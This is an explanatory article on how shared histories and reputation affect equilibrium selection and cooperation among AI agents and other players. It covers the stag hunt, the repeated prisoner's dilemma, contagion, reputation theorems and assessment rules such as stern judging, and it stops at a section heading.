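# How Shared Histories and Reputation Affect Coordination Among Multiple AI Agents

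## Why a group can get stuck in the worse of two stable outcomes

Agents that interact repeatedly can often settle into more than one stable pattern. For example, everyone may keep agreements, or no one may, and in either case an agent that breaks the pattern alone ends up worse off. One pattern may be worth far more to the group than the other. Game theorists call the question of which pattern a group ends up in, and why, "equilibrium selection". Economists, philosophers and biologists have studied it for decades, and computer scientists now do too because AI systems increasingly trade, negotiate and work with one another.

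A common proposal for moving a group to the better outcome is to make its history visible. If every agent can look up what the others did before, an agent that cheats today may be worse off tomorrow. This holds under conditions that can be stated exactly, but even then the group may not cooperate.

### Three games

The stag hunt is the simplest game with this problem. In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a deer if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may run off after a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) assigns payoffs to a version with two hunters. If both go for the stag, they get 4 each. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and a lone stag hunter gets 0.

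An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. Hunting stag together is one, because a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3. Hunting hare is another, because a hunter who switches to stag alone drops from 3 to 0. The stag equilibrium is better for both hunters but riskier. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability q, hunting stag yields 4q on average, which beats the 3 from hare only when q is above 75%. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so puts the odds at fifty-fifty, chooses hare. Game theorists therefore call hare the risk-dominant equilibrium.

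The prisoner's dilemma is harsher. Each of two agents cooperates or defects, and one agent's payoffs are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting pays more in both columns, so in a single play mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both agents would rather have 2 than 1. (The same four numbers appear in a benchmark for language models by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *CoopEval*.)

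Research on reputation mostly uses the donation game, in which a donor can give up an amount c to provide a recipient with a larger benefit b. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) treats it as a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, which is correct when both members of a pair decide at once whether to give. With c = 1 and b = 2, each agent gets 1 if both give and 0 if neither does. If only one gives, the giver loses 1 and the recipient gains 2. Adding 1 to every payoff gives the table above.

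### What repetition does to the dilemma

Suppose now that the same two agents may meet again. After each round, another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability, which works like the weight an agent puts on future payoffs. At δ = 0.8, a game lasts five rounds on average. The random ending matters because if both agents knew which round was the last, neither could punish a defection there, so both would defect. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning would rule out cooperation in every earlier round.

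Consider only two strategies. A conditional cooperator cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good (the textbooks call this grim trigger). An unconditional defector always defects. A payoff of x in every round, starting now, has an expected total of x + δx + δ²x + …, which equals x/(1 − δ). The expected totals are therefore:

- conditional cooperator with conditional cooperator: 2/(1 − δ)
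- defector with conditional cooperator: 3 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, 3 once and then 1 per round
- conditional cooperator with defector: 0 + δ/(1 − δ)
- defector with defector: 1/(1 − δ)

Mutual conditional cooperation is an equilibrium if an agent with a cooperating partner does no better by defecting:

- 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)
- multiply by (1 − δ): 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ
- simplify: 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ
- so δ ≥ 1/2

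Delaying defection does not help, because the same comparison applies in any later round. The threat is also credible, because once both agents are defecting, neither gains by stopping alone. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments, gives the general condition as δ ≥ g/(1 + g), where g is the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With these payoffs, g = (3 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 1.

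At δ = 0.8 the expected totals for the whole game come to:

| | Partner cooperates conditionally | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates conditionally | 10 | 4 |
| Agent always defects | 7 | 5 |

This is a stag hunt. The best reply to a conditional cooperator is to cooperate conditionally, which earns 10 rather than 7, and the best reply to a defector is to defect, which earns 5 rather than 4. Skyrms worked through the same transformation with δ = 0.6 and every payoff higher by 1. He concluded that repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt's problem of trust rather than solving it.

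### How many others have to cooperate

How much trust does an agent need? Let a share p of the other agents be conditional cooperators and the rest defectors, and suppose that an agent cannot tell beforehand which kind it has drawn. Its expected totals are:

- cooperating conditionally: p × 2/(1 − δ) + (1 − p) × δ/(1 − δ)
- always defecting: p × [3 + δ/(1 − δ)] + (1 − p) × 1/(1 − δ)

Multiply both by (1 − δ) to clear the fractions:

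- cooperating conditionally: 2p + (1 − p)δ = 2p + δ − pδ
- always defecting: p(3 − 2δ) + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p − 2pδ

Subtract the second line from the first:

- difference: pδ − (1 − δ)
- this is zero or more when p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

At δ = 0.8 the threshold is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. Cooperating in the first round lowers the agent's payoff by 1, whoever the partner is. If the partner is a conditional cooperator, the agent earns 1 more in every later round than it would have earned by defecting, and at δ = 0.8 it can expect four later rounds. An agent that cooperates therefore gives up 1 for certain in exchange for a probability p of gaining 4.

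The threshold falls quickly as δ rises. At δ = 1/2, where cooperation first becomes an equilibrium, the threshold is 100%, so an agent must be certain that its partner will cooperate. It falls to 50% at δ = 2/3, where conditional cooperation becomes risk-dominant in this two-strategy game, and to 11% at δ = 0.9. Dal Bó and Fréchette treat the threshold as a measure of how fragile cooperation is when agents are unsure of each other. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczon, Vespa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as experimentally validated for people playing in pairs.

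The lone cooperator's payoff affects the threshold but not the equilibrium condition. If it falls from 0 to −2 and the other payoffs stay the same, mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2, because nobody cooperates alone in that equilibrium. But at δ = 0.8, the share of cooperators an agent needs for cooperation to be its better choice doubles from 25% to 50%. Two groups can therefore have the same cooperative equilibrium but very different chances of reaching it.

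### From pairs to groups

In a fixed pair, each agent remembers what its partner did. Larger groups often use random matching, where each agent gets a new partner from the group every round and can rarely reward or punish the previous one. Under private monitoring, where an agent sees only what happened in its own encounters, a defector moves on to strangers who can't tell that it defected. The group can still punish defection indirectly. *Community Enforcement beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2010) discusses "contagion", in which an agent that meets a defection starts defecting on everyone, its later partners do the same, and the defection eventually reaches the agent that began it. This is crude because it punishes the whole group for one agent's act.

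A public record, information about past actions that every member can see, does much better. Suppose conditional cooperators cooperate with anyone in good standing, and an agent keeps its good standing when it defects against a known defector. In a large group, a conditional cooperator again earns 1 less than a defector in the first round. From the second round on, it earns 2 from the share p of partners who cooperate and 1 from the rest, an average of 1 + p. A defector, whom everybody can now recognise, earns 1. The advantage is p per round over an expected δ/(1 − δ) further rounds, so the threshold for p is again (1 − δ)/δ. With a good enough record, strangers are therefore in the same position as a fixed pair. The difficulty is that the record has to distinguish defections that punished a cheat from defections that were themselves cheating.

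### Possible and chosen

With such a record and δ = 0.8, universal conditional cooperation is an equilibrium, but universal defection is still one too, as it was without the record. An agent that starts cooperating among defectors loses 1 in the first round and gets nothing back, even if the record shows its cooperation accurately. Each agent may therefore be willing to cooperate if others do but have no reason to go first. In a group of 21, at least five of the other twenty would have to cooperate conditionally for an agent to break even by joining them.

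Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the one-off game, then repetition, or a sufficiently detailed record of partners' histories, can sustain it in equilibrium once δ is high enough. They add that unconditional defection by everyone remains an equilibrium in their social dilemmas. The classical "folk theorem" goes further and establishes that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure alone. These include many outcomes between full cooperation and none, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one over another.

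Getting out of the bad equilibrium is hard even for agents that adapt. Skyrms considers a population in which more successful strategies spread. When nearly everyone hunts hare, hare hunters earn the most, so the population returns to hunting hare. Occasional random experiments will eventually move it to stag, but they will also move it back. When experiments are rare, the population spends almost all its time in the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is hare in his stag hunt. In the repeated dilemma at δ = 0.8, with only the two strategies above, the same result favours cooperation. However, the result concerns the very long run, and a group may first remain in universal defection for a long time.

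A record might help in three ways, which are easy to confuse. The most familiar is punishment. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008), a survey of reputation in markets, describes a seller who could always shirk but refrains because buyers who hear of it would stay away. In this case the record lowers the payoff from defecting, so it can create a cooperative equilibrium where there was none, but it does not make agents expect that equilibrium.

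A record can also change what an agent expects from the group. An agent that sees widespread cooperation in the past may put p above 25% and cooperate too. But in a group that has always defected, the record is accurate evidence that the next partner will defect, so every agent that reads it has a sound reason to keep defecting.

Finally, a record can identify what type of agent a partner is. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis distinguish this from punishment, because buyers may simply be learning whether a consultant is any good, which the consultant cannot change. Suppose that only 20% of a group are conditional cooperators, with δ at 0.8 and fixed pairs. An agent that cooperates with every partner expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, less than the 5.4 it would get by always defecting. If a record of earlier games lets it recognise the cooperators, it can cooperate with them and defect on the rest, which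 raises its expected payoff to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.0. The effect is stronger when agents can choose their partners. In a model that Skyrms built with Robin Pemantle, stag hunters learn to seek each other out, and if they do so quickly enough, the hare hunters gradually switch to hunting stag through imitation.

### Agents that learn instead of calculating

All of this assumes that agents know the payoffs, form beliefs about the others and pick the best reply, but AI agents don't necessarily do any of these things.

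A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent estimates the long-run reward from each action in each situation, updates its estimates after every round, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. When several agents learn at once, each one's estimates are based on how its partners behaved before they changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts an experiment by Hu and Wellman on a grid game with a single equilibrium solution. Agents that each ran Q-learning independently converged in 20% of trials, while agents using a method that also let them observe one another's rewards converged in 100%.

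When a game has two equilibria, the agents' learning rule can determine which one they reach. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared two rules in a stag hunt. Plain policy-gradient learners, which shift towards actions that have earned higher rewards, ended at hare, the worse equilibrium, from most starting points. Learners that took account of their partner's learning tended to end at stag. In *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a two-stage stag hunt run 100 times under a noisy best-reply rule settled on hare, although the paper's theory implies that a different rule would select stag. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), changing a single risk-aversion setting moved the agents from joint returns near 60 to returns near 20. A programmer's choice of learning rule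 or risk setting, which is not part of the game's payoffs, can therefore lead a group to miss the better outcome.

A language-model agent works differently. It reads the rules and the history as text and writes down a move. It has usually had no experience of losing points in that game, and it brings habits from its training that the payoffs did not shape. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models cooperated at high rates, often unconditionally or by copying the partner's last move. Their cooperation hardly responded to δ or to the reward for cooperating, although an agent that weighed future payoffs would respond to both. So when language models cooperate in the presence of a record, the threshold may not explain why. Finding out whether the record made a difference requires comparing the same models with and without it.

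## Theory from 1982 to 2004: when a visible past supports cooperation

A visible past can make cooperation an equilibrium. Under much narrower conditions, it can also rule out the worse equilibrium, which is a stronger result because it predicts what agents will do, not just what they could do. Economists proved the central theorems of both kinds between 1982 and 2004, in two fairly separate lines of work. In models of community enforcement, the group punishes agents that cheat. In models of reputation, agents are unsure what kind of agent they face, and a patient agent can use its record to change what others believe about it.

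### A known last round

In the prisoner's dilemma above, agents never cooperate if they know which round is last. They defect in that round because nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, however long the game is.

A public record does not help agents cooperate when they know which round is last, because an entry matters only if someone will later act on it. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that in a donation game with a known last round, universal defection is the only outcome in which every agent's plan remains its best choice at every stage, even if all agents see everything.

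The argument requires the last round to be common knowledge, which means that each agent knows which round is last, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* contains a proof that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. The argument doesn't apply to an open-ended game, because it has no known last round.

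### The condition with a public record

Zhu and colleagues study an open-ended donation game in which agents alternate between the roles of donor and recipient. In each round, a donor can give up c so that a recipient gains b. Agents meet new partners every round, so the recipient never repays the donor directly. Everyone can see who gave and who refused.

Let all donors give to recipients in good standing and refuse those that have wrongly refused someone else. A donor facing a recipient in good standing then has two options:

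- give, now and whenever it is the donor: −c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²)
- refuse: 0 now, and 0 afterwards, because nobody will give to it and it has no reason to give to anyone

Giving is at least as good when the first total is zero or more:

- δb − c ≥ 0
- so δ ≥ c/b

The donor gives up c today and receives b tomorrow with probability δ. With c = 1 and b = 2, the condition is δ ≥ 1/2, the same as for the fixed pair in the prisoner's dilemma. If b is ten times c, δ ≥ 0.1 is enough.

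The simple ratio depends on the roles alternating. If a coin toss decided the roles in each round, a donor might have to give several times before receiving anything. Each later round would be worth (b − c)/2 on average to a donor in good standing, and the same comparison would give δ ≥ 2c/(b + c), which is 2/3 when c = 1 and b = 2.

Under perfect public information, the condition for cooperation does not depend on the size of the group. Wolitzky (2022) makes this point about repeated games in general in *Cooperation in Large Societies*. Whether the group has ten members or ten thousand, a cheat's partner in the next round knows about the cheating.

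The rule needs the word "wrongly". If a donor also lost its good standing for refusing a known cheat, it would do better to give to the cheat, and the threat of refusal would no longer be credible. Researchers went on to study what a record must contain to prevent this.

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), by Michihiro Kandori, shows more generally that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that is updated by a fixed procedure. But a good label is worth protecting only if an agent expects to meet enough others that have one, as Duffy and Ochs (2008) explain in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*. Kandori's solution is to let a cheat's bad label expire after a number of rounds, so that bad labels do not build up in the group.

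None of this removes the bad equilibrium, in which every donor refuses everyone.

### Cooperation with no record

Kandori also proved, more surprisingly, that cooperation can be an equilibrium when agents meet at random, cannot recognise one another and know only what happened to them. An agent that meets a defection starts defecting on everybody, and the threat of this contagion, described earlier, sustains cooperation.

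Defection spreads quickly by contagion. While defectors are rare, almost every one meets and converts a cooperator each round, so their number roughly doubles. In a group of 1,000, a single defector becomes about 640 in ten rounds. In a group of a million, reaching the same share takes about twenty rounds, only twice as long.

Until then the defector profits, earning 3 in most rounds, where a cooperator would earn 2. By a rough calculation with these payoffs, the eventual loss outweighs this gain once δ reaches about 0.93 for 1,000 agents and 0.965 for a million. With a public record, a δ of 0.5 would be enough for either group.

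Agents may not carry out this threat. An agent that meets a defector in the first round knows that most of the group is still cooperating. Defecting in turn would help destroy a group it still benefits from, so a patient agent may prefer to absorb the loss and keep cooperating. But if agents do not pass the defection on, cheating carries no penalty.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this by making the punishment milder. The collapse is just bad enough that an agent gains nothing by starting it. An agent that has already met a defector then prefers to defect, because defecting becomes more attractive as more of the group defects. One way to soften the punishment is a public random signal, such as a number that everyone sees after each round, with some values meaning that the whole group should start cooperating again. Ellison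 also gave a version without a public signal, in which the agents' response to a defection depends on the round number.

Contagion is harder to sustain outside the prisoner's dilemma. In Wolitzky's example, sellers choose high or low quality and buyers decide whether to buy. A buyer who gets a bad product in the first round should believe that nearly all other sellers are still honest, so the buyer would lose by refusing to buy from them. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) avoided this problem with a long opening phase in which nobody reacts to a defection. By the time a buyer is supposed to stop buying, it can believe that the defections began long ago and that many others already know about them.

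### Why contagion is fragile

Players cannot tell a mistake from a deliberate betrayal, so under Kandori's original strategy one mistake would eventually end cooperation for good. Ellison's restarts limit the damage, and he proved that his equilibrium survives small amounts of noise and remains nearly efficient. But his proof assumes that the group's size is fixed and that errors are rare for a group of that size. Wolitzky notes that the guarantee no longer holds if a larger group also makes more errors in total.

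Agents that never cooperate do more harm than random mistakes. Wolitzky reports a theorem he proved with Takuo Sugaya about anonymous groups in which each member has some small fixed chance of being an agent that always defects. If such a group is large enough, average payoffs in every equilibrium are close to those of universal defection, however patient the other agents are.

For example, if each of 1,000 agents has a 5% chance of being a permanent defector, the group should expect about 50 of them, but 43 or 57 would not be unusual. If an ordinary agent defects in every round, the group looks to everyone else exactly as it would with 51 permanent defectors instead of 50, and 51 is almost as likely as 50. The other agents can't respond strongly to such a small difference without also responding strongly to chance. The ordinary agent therefore faces almost no penalty for defecting, and since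 defection earns more in every round, it defects.

Recognising partners helps only if the same partners meet again soon enough. With 1,000 agents and δ at 0.99, the game lasts 100 rounds on average, but a given pair meets only about once every 1,000 rounds. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that cooperation fails in this case too. It fails even if each agent also sees the latest action of a few randomly chosen others, because the information is spread too thinly across the group. Cooperation becomes possible again when partners can talk before acting and share what they know about everyone else.

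So contagion proves that cooperation does not require a record, but it is a poor guide to what large groups can achieve without one. Zhu and colleagues go further, stating that without public information, defection is the only equilibrium of their donation game. That is hard to reconcile with Kandori's and Ellison's results if the group is finite. But Zhu and colleagues also assume that no two agents ever meet twice, which requires infinitely many agents if the game never ends. In such a population, defection spreading through random meetings would almost never get back to the agent that started it.

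### A small doubt about the partner

All the arguments so far assume that every agent is the ordinary, calculating kind, or that a fixed fraction is not. In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson asked what happens when an agent is unsure which kind its partner is. They wanted to explain why people in experiments cooperate for a long time in prisoner's dilemmas with a known end, even though the unravelling argument rules cooperation out.

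In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) model two players, Row and Col, who play a fixed number of rounds. Col believes there is a small chance that Row can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Row is actually an ordinary player. If Row defects after Col has cooperated, Col learns this, the unravelling argument applies to the remaining rounds, and both defect to the end. As long as Row imitates tit-for-tat, Col cannot tell which kind of player Row is, and has a reason to keep cooperating in case Row can only play tit-for-tat. Row therefore stands to lose Col's cooperation by defecting.

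To work out how long the imitation lasts, we set the payoff for mutual defection to 0. In each round, mutual cooperation is then worth 1, defecting on a cooperator 2, and cooperating with a defector −1. We write ε for the probability Col assigns to facing a real tit-for-tat player, and n for the number of rounds left, including the current one.

- If Row defects now, it gets at most 2 in total, because everything afterwards is worth 0.
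- If Row plays tit-for-tat, it gets at least −1 in this round.
- From the later rounds it gets at least ε(n − 2) − 5. Col can secure nearly ε per round by cooperating until Row defects, and a player using tit-for-tat never falls more than 3 points behind its partner.
- Imitating is better when −1 + ε(n − 2) − 5 > 2, that is, when n > 8/ε + 2.

With ε at 1%, Row imitates tit-for-tat as long as more than 802 rounds remain, which covers at least the first 9,198 rounds of a 10,000-round game. With ε at 10%, the threshold falls to 82 rounds. Kreps and colleagues say that these bounds are loose and that actual cooperation should last longer. The threshold depends on ε and the payoffs but not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players defect in only a small share of the rounds.

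Cooperation can occur even when Col knows that Row is ordinary, if Row isn't sure that Col knows. Row then imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving Col, and Col acts deceived because it benefits from the cooperation. Kreps and colleagues show that this can continue through further layers of uncertainty, such as when Row knows that Col knows but Col isn't sure of that, as long as it never becomes common knowledge that Row is ordinary.

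These results depend heavily on which unusual type the players consider possible. Wolitzky's lecture slides, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (2024), describe a 1986 theorem by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin. It shows that, in a long enough game, a theorist can support almost any average payoff above that of the one-off equilibrium by choosing a suitable type and giving it a small probability.

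Kreps and colleagues themselves found a version of the problem in their second model, where each player thinks that the other may enjoy mutual cooperation and so prefer cooperating with a cooperator to exploiting it. Long cooperation is then one equilibrium, but others have no cooperation. The problem remains even if each player is certain that the other enjoys cooperating, because the game is then a stag hunt, in which each cooperates only if it expects the other to. They call this "boot-strapping" cooperation.

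### One patient player and many brief partners

Seven years later, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) showed in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* that, in every equilibrium, a sufficiently patient long-lived player earns nearly as much as if it could publicly commit to an action. This player faces a series of partners, each of whom plays once, cares only about that round and sees everything the long-lived player did before. The result assumes that the partners give some positive probability to a "commitment type", which always plays the action the long-lived player would most like to commit to, though other types may also be possible.

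In a stag hunt, for example, a player who chooses Stag gets 4 if the partner also chooses Stag and 0 if not, while a player who chooses Hare gets 2 either way. A partner therefore chooses Stag if it believes the other player will do so with a probability above 1/2. At the start, partners think there is a 1% chance that the long-lived player is a type that always chooses Stag.

If an ordinary long-lived player always chose Hare, partners would expect Stag 1% of the time and choose Hare too. But if the player then hunted stag once, partners would become certain that they faced the commitment type, since only that type was expected to hunt stag. Their belief would rise from 1% to 100%, and the next partner would hunt stag. The player would lose 2 in one round and gain 2 in every later one. For any δ above 1/2, this leaves the player better off, so universal hare hunting is not an equilibrium.

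In other possible equilibria, an ordinary player sometimes hunts stag, so partners learn more slowly from seeing it. Fudenberg and Levine's argument limits how slowly they learn. Suppose partners currently believe with probability μ that the player is the commitment type, and expect Stag this round with probability p, counting both types. The commitment type always hunts stag, so by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence, their belief after seeing Stag is μ/p. If p was 1/2 or less, the belief at least doubles.

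Suppose the long-lived player hunts stag in every round. Each time a partner doubts it enough to choose Hare, p is at most 1/2, so the belief at least doubles, from 1% to 2%, then 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%. A seventh doubling would take it above 100%, so partners can choose Hare at most six times, whether or not those rounds are consecutive. The general limit is log μ₀ / log(1/2), where μ₀ is the starting belief, which gives 6.6 here.

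In the worst case, all six doubts come at the start, and the player gets 0 in each of the first six rounds and 4 in every round after that. Its average payoff per round, with each round weighted δ times as much as the one before, is 4δ⁶. An ordinary player could always follow this plan, so no equilibrium can give it less than 4δ⁶. This bound is about 3.8 at δ = 0.99 and about 2.1 at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.8 it is about 1.0, less than the 2 that Hare guarantees, so the argument does not raise the guaranteed payoff of a player that impatient.

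The starting belief has little effect as long as it is above zero. Even if partners start with a belief of one in a million, they could doubt the player at most nineteen times. The risk in the game has a larger effect. In Skyrms's version, where a hare is worth 3, a partner needs to be 75% confident before cooperating. Each doubt then raises the belief by only a third, so partners who start at 1% could doubt the player up to sixteen times.

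Wolitzky stresses that partners may never become convinced that the player is committed. They may instead come to think that it is an ordinary player that behaves well for its own reasons. Either way, they cannot keep expecting it to play Hare after so many rounds of Stag.

This result is an answer to the problem of equilibrium selection. In the lecture slides *Reputation*, Manea contrasts it with the case in which everyone knows that the long-lived player is ordinary. In that case, a patient player can get a wide range of payoffs in equilibrium. A small probability that the player is of the right type rules out the low payoffs.

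The record matters here as evidence. If partners could not see earlier rounds, each would start with the same 1% belief and hunt hare. Partners use the record to choose what is best for themselves, not to punish anyone.

The result has demanding conditions, however. The general theorem requires the player to be extremely patient. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) identifies this as crucial, since the player must expect, with high probability, to play very many rounds, or it may never recover what it lost by persuading its early partners. Each partner must play only one round and must want to cooperate once it expects cooperation, as in a stag hunt. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a partner defects even if it is certain that the player will cooperate, so a reputation for cooperating does not help the player.

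### Reputations that fade

In Fudenberg and Levine's 1989 model, partners see past actions exactly. The two showed in a later paper that a patient player can still earn a good average payoff when observation is noisy. But Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that under noisy observation a player cannot permanently keep a reputation for acting against its immediate interest.

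A seller may be tempted to cut quality whenever customers trust it. Suppose buyers are 99% sure that a seller is an honest type, think any other seller would cheat, and know that 10% of reviews are wrong. After one bad review, they are still about 92% sure, because a mistaken review is far more likely than a dishonest seller. If they had started at 50%, the same review would have cut their confidence to 10%. A seller with an excellent reputation can therefore cheat now and then with little damage to that reputation, and a seller that isn't the honest type does. Eventually there are too many bad reviews for mistakes to explain, and buyers work out that the seller is not the honest type.

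This result is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's because the two concern different stretches of time. At δ = 0.99, everything after round 500 carries less than 1% of the total weight in the player's payoff. The player can therefore do very well overall even though its reputation eventually disappears, but the customers who arrive later lose.

Cripps and colleagues' theorem does not cover the stag hunt. It applies only to types whose behaviour, together with the partner's best reply, is not an equilibrium of the one-off game. In the stag hunt, once partners hunt stag, the long-lived player wants to hunt stag too, so it gains nothing by exploiting its reputation and hunting hare.

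Economists have also found ways in which reputations can last or return. One is a small chance in every round that the player changes type, as when a shop gets a new owner, so the player always has a reason to keep proving its type. Wolitzky's slides also describe a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which customers see only the last few periods. This short record can produce an endless cycle in which the seller exploits its customers whenever its visible record is clean, then behaves well while trust slowly recovers.

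### Partners that also look ahead

An agent that plays once only needs to know what its partner will do now. A long-lived agent also has to consider how its partner will react later, and past behaviour is weaker evidence about that. The agent may suspect that its partner will cooperate only until the agent responds, and will then turn on it. No amount of cooperation can disprove this if the agent has not yet responded. For this reason, Fudenberg and Levine's theorem can fail even when one player is far more patient than the other.

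Noise can help in that case. If any observation is possible after any action, partners occasionally see how the player reacts to things that would otherwise never happen, and so they learn its whole strategy. It can also help if partners think the player might be a type that punishes them for not cooperating.

Equal patience makes matters worse. A patient player will go through many bad rounds to convince its partner, but a patient partner will also hold out longer, because it cares more about later rewards it might forfeit by giving in. Because these two effects grow together, making both players more patient does not settle which of them gives in first. If they want different outcomes, such as different meeting places, they cannot both succeed, however patient they are.

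Even players that want the same thing may fail to coordinate. Wolitzky's slides present a result that Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas proved in 1997. In their game, both players get 1 if both choose a particular action, and 0 otherwise. Each player has a small probability of being committed to that action. If this probability is small enough and both players are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which both earn close to nothing, even though one would expect either to be able to force the good outcome by repeating the action. The theorem concerns that game and not every stag hunt, but it shows that common interests, patience and a complete view of the past don't guarantee the better outcome. Wolitzky describes games with two long-lived reputation-builders as generally not well understood.

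### When every member is long-lived

When all the agents in a group stay, each has a reputation to build and is also a partner the others must persuade. In the stag hunt with a 1% belief, an agent that goes first may have to accept 0 instead of 2 in up to six rounds, even if its partners respond as readily as one-round players, and they may hold out for longer. Each member would therefore rather let another go first. If some members do build a reputation for hunting stag, the others have a reason to hunt stag with them, but not necessarily with one another.

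Building a reputation for cooperation is harder in a group that already has a bad history. The commitment type in Fudenberg and Levine's basic model never hunts hare. Once an agent has done so in full view, its partners assign zero probability to its being this type, and by Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise that probability. An accurate and permanent record therefore removes the uncertainty that would have let the agent change its partners' expectations. The agent could start again only if its partners thought it might have changed since.

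Community enforcement does apply to such groups, but it only establishes that cooperation can last once the agents expect it. Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, point out that the agents have to agree, without discussion, on both the outcome and the threat that supports it. Camera and Casari see no solid basis in theory or evidence for many economic models' assumption that agents will settle on the most efficient equilibrium available. Wolitzky's survey mentions the same gap, which Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis call the "missing choreographer". He writes that theorists have studied whether larger groups find it harder to coordinate in one-off games, but in 2022 he knew of no such work on repeated games.

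## Rules for judging a record, from 1998

To decide how to treat a partner, an agent needs both a record of the partner's past actions and a rule for judging them. The theorems above mostly assumed a good rule, since a donor lost its good standing only if it refused someone "wrongly". From 1998, biologists compared rules for deciding which refusals are wrong. Economists later worked out how much cooperation is possible when the record lacks the information required to apply such rules.

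### Image scoring and justified refusals

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed the simplest rule, image scoring, in 1998. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* explains that a donor's reputation under this rule depends only on whether it helped, whatever the recipient's reputation. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, describe a version in which an agent looks at its partner's last k actions and defects if at least m of them were defections. When k and m are both 1, an agent has a good image if it helped last time and a bad one if it refused.

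Suppose X refuses to help Y for no good reason. Y later meets X and refuses to help, which is the only penalty X can face for defecting. But Y now has a refusal on its own record, so the next agent to meet Y cannot tell it apart from X.

Y therefore does better to help X than to punish it. The word "wrongly" in the earlier rule prevented this problem. In the donation game with alternating roles, c = 1, b = 2 and δ = 0.8, Y saves 1 now by refusing X but loses help worth 1.6 in the next round, after weighting by δ. If every agent reasons this way, defectors keep receiving help, and it is no longer worth giving help to keep a good image.

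The flaw stays hidden while everyone helps, because nobody has a bad image, but mistakes expose it. In 2001, Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein found in simulations that cooperation under image scoring was unstable. Two years later, Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd mathematically analysed the case where agents see only the last action. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, this work showed that image scoring cannot stabilise cooperation when agents sometimes fail to help despite intending to.

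### Four ways to judge the same act

An assessment rule turns an observed action into a good or bad reputation. If it uses the donor's action and the recipient's reputation, it has four cases to settle, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, encode each one as four bits. Four of the sixteen come up repeatedly in research on reputation, and they give the donor these new reputations:

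| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

The rules agree about good recipients and differ only about bad ones. Now let X, Y and Z all start with good reputations, and let X defect once. After that, donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones:

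| Event | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X refuses Y | X turns bad | X turns bad | X turns bad | X turns bad |
| Y meets X and refuses | Y turns bad | Y stays good | Y stays good | Y turns bad |
| Z meets Y | Z refuses and turns bad | Z helps and stays good | Z helps and stays good | Z refuses and turns bad |

Under image scoring and shunning, one defection has given all three agents bad reputations. Any of them can still recover under image scoring by helping somebody, but shunning requires helping a good recipient, and none is left. Under simple standing and stern judging, only X has a bad reputation, and X regains a good one as soon as it helps Y or Z.

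The two successful rules differ in how they judge Y if it helps X. Y keeps its good reputation under simple standing but loses it under stern judging, so stern judging gives agents a stronger reason to punish. Under simple standing, Y's only reason to refuse is to save c.

### The search for the leading eight

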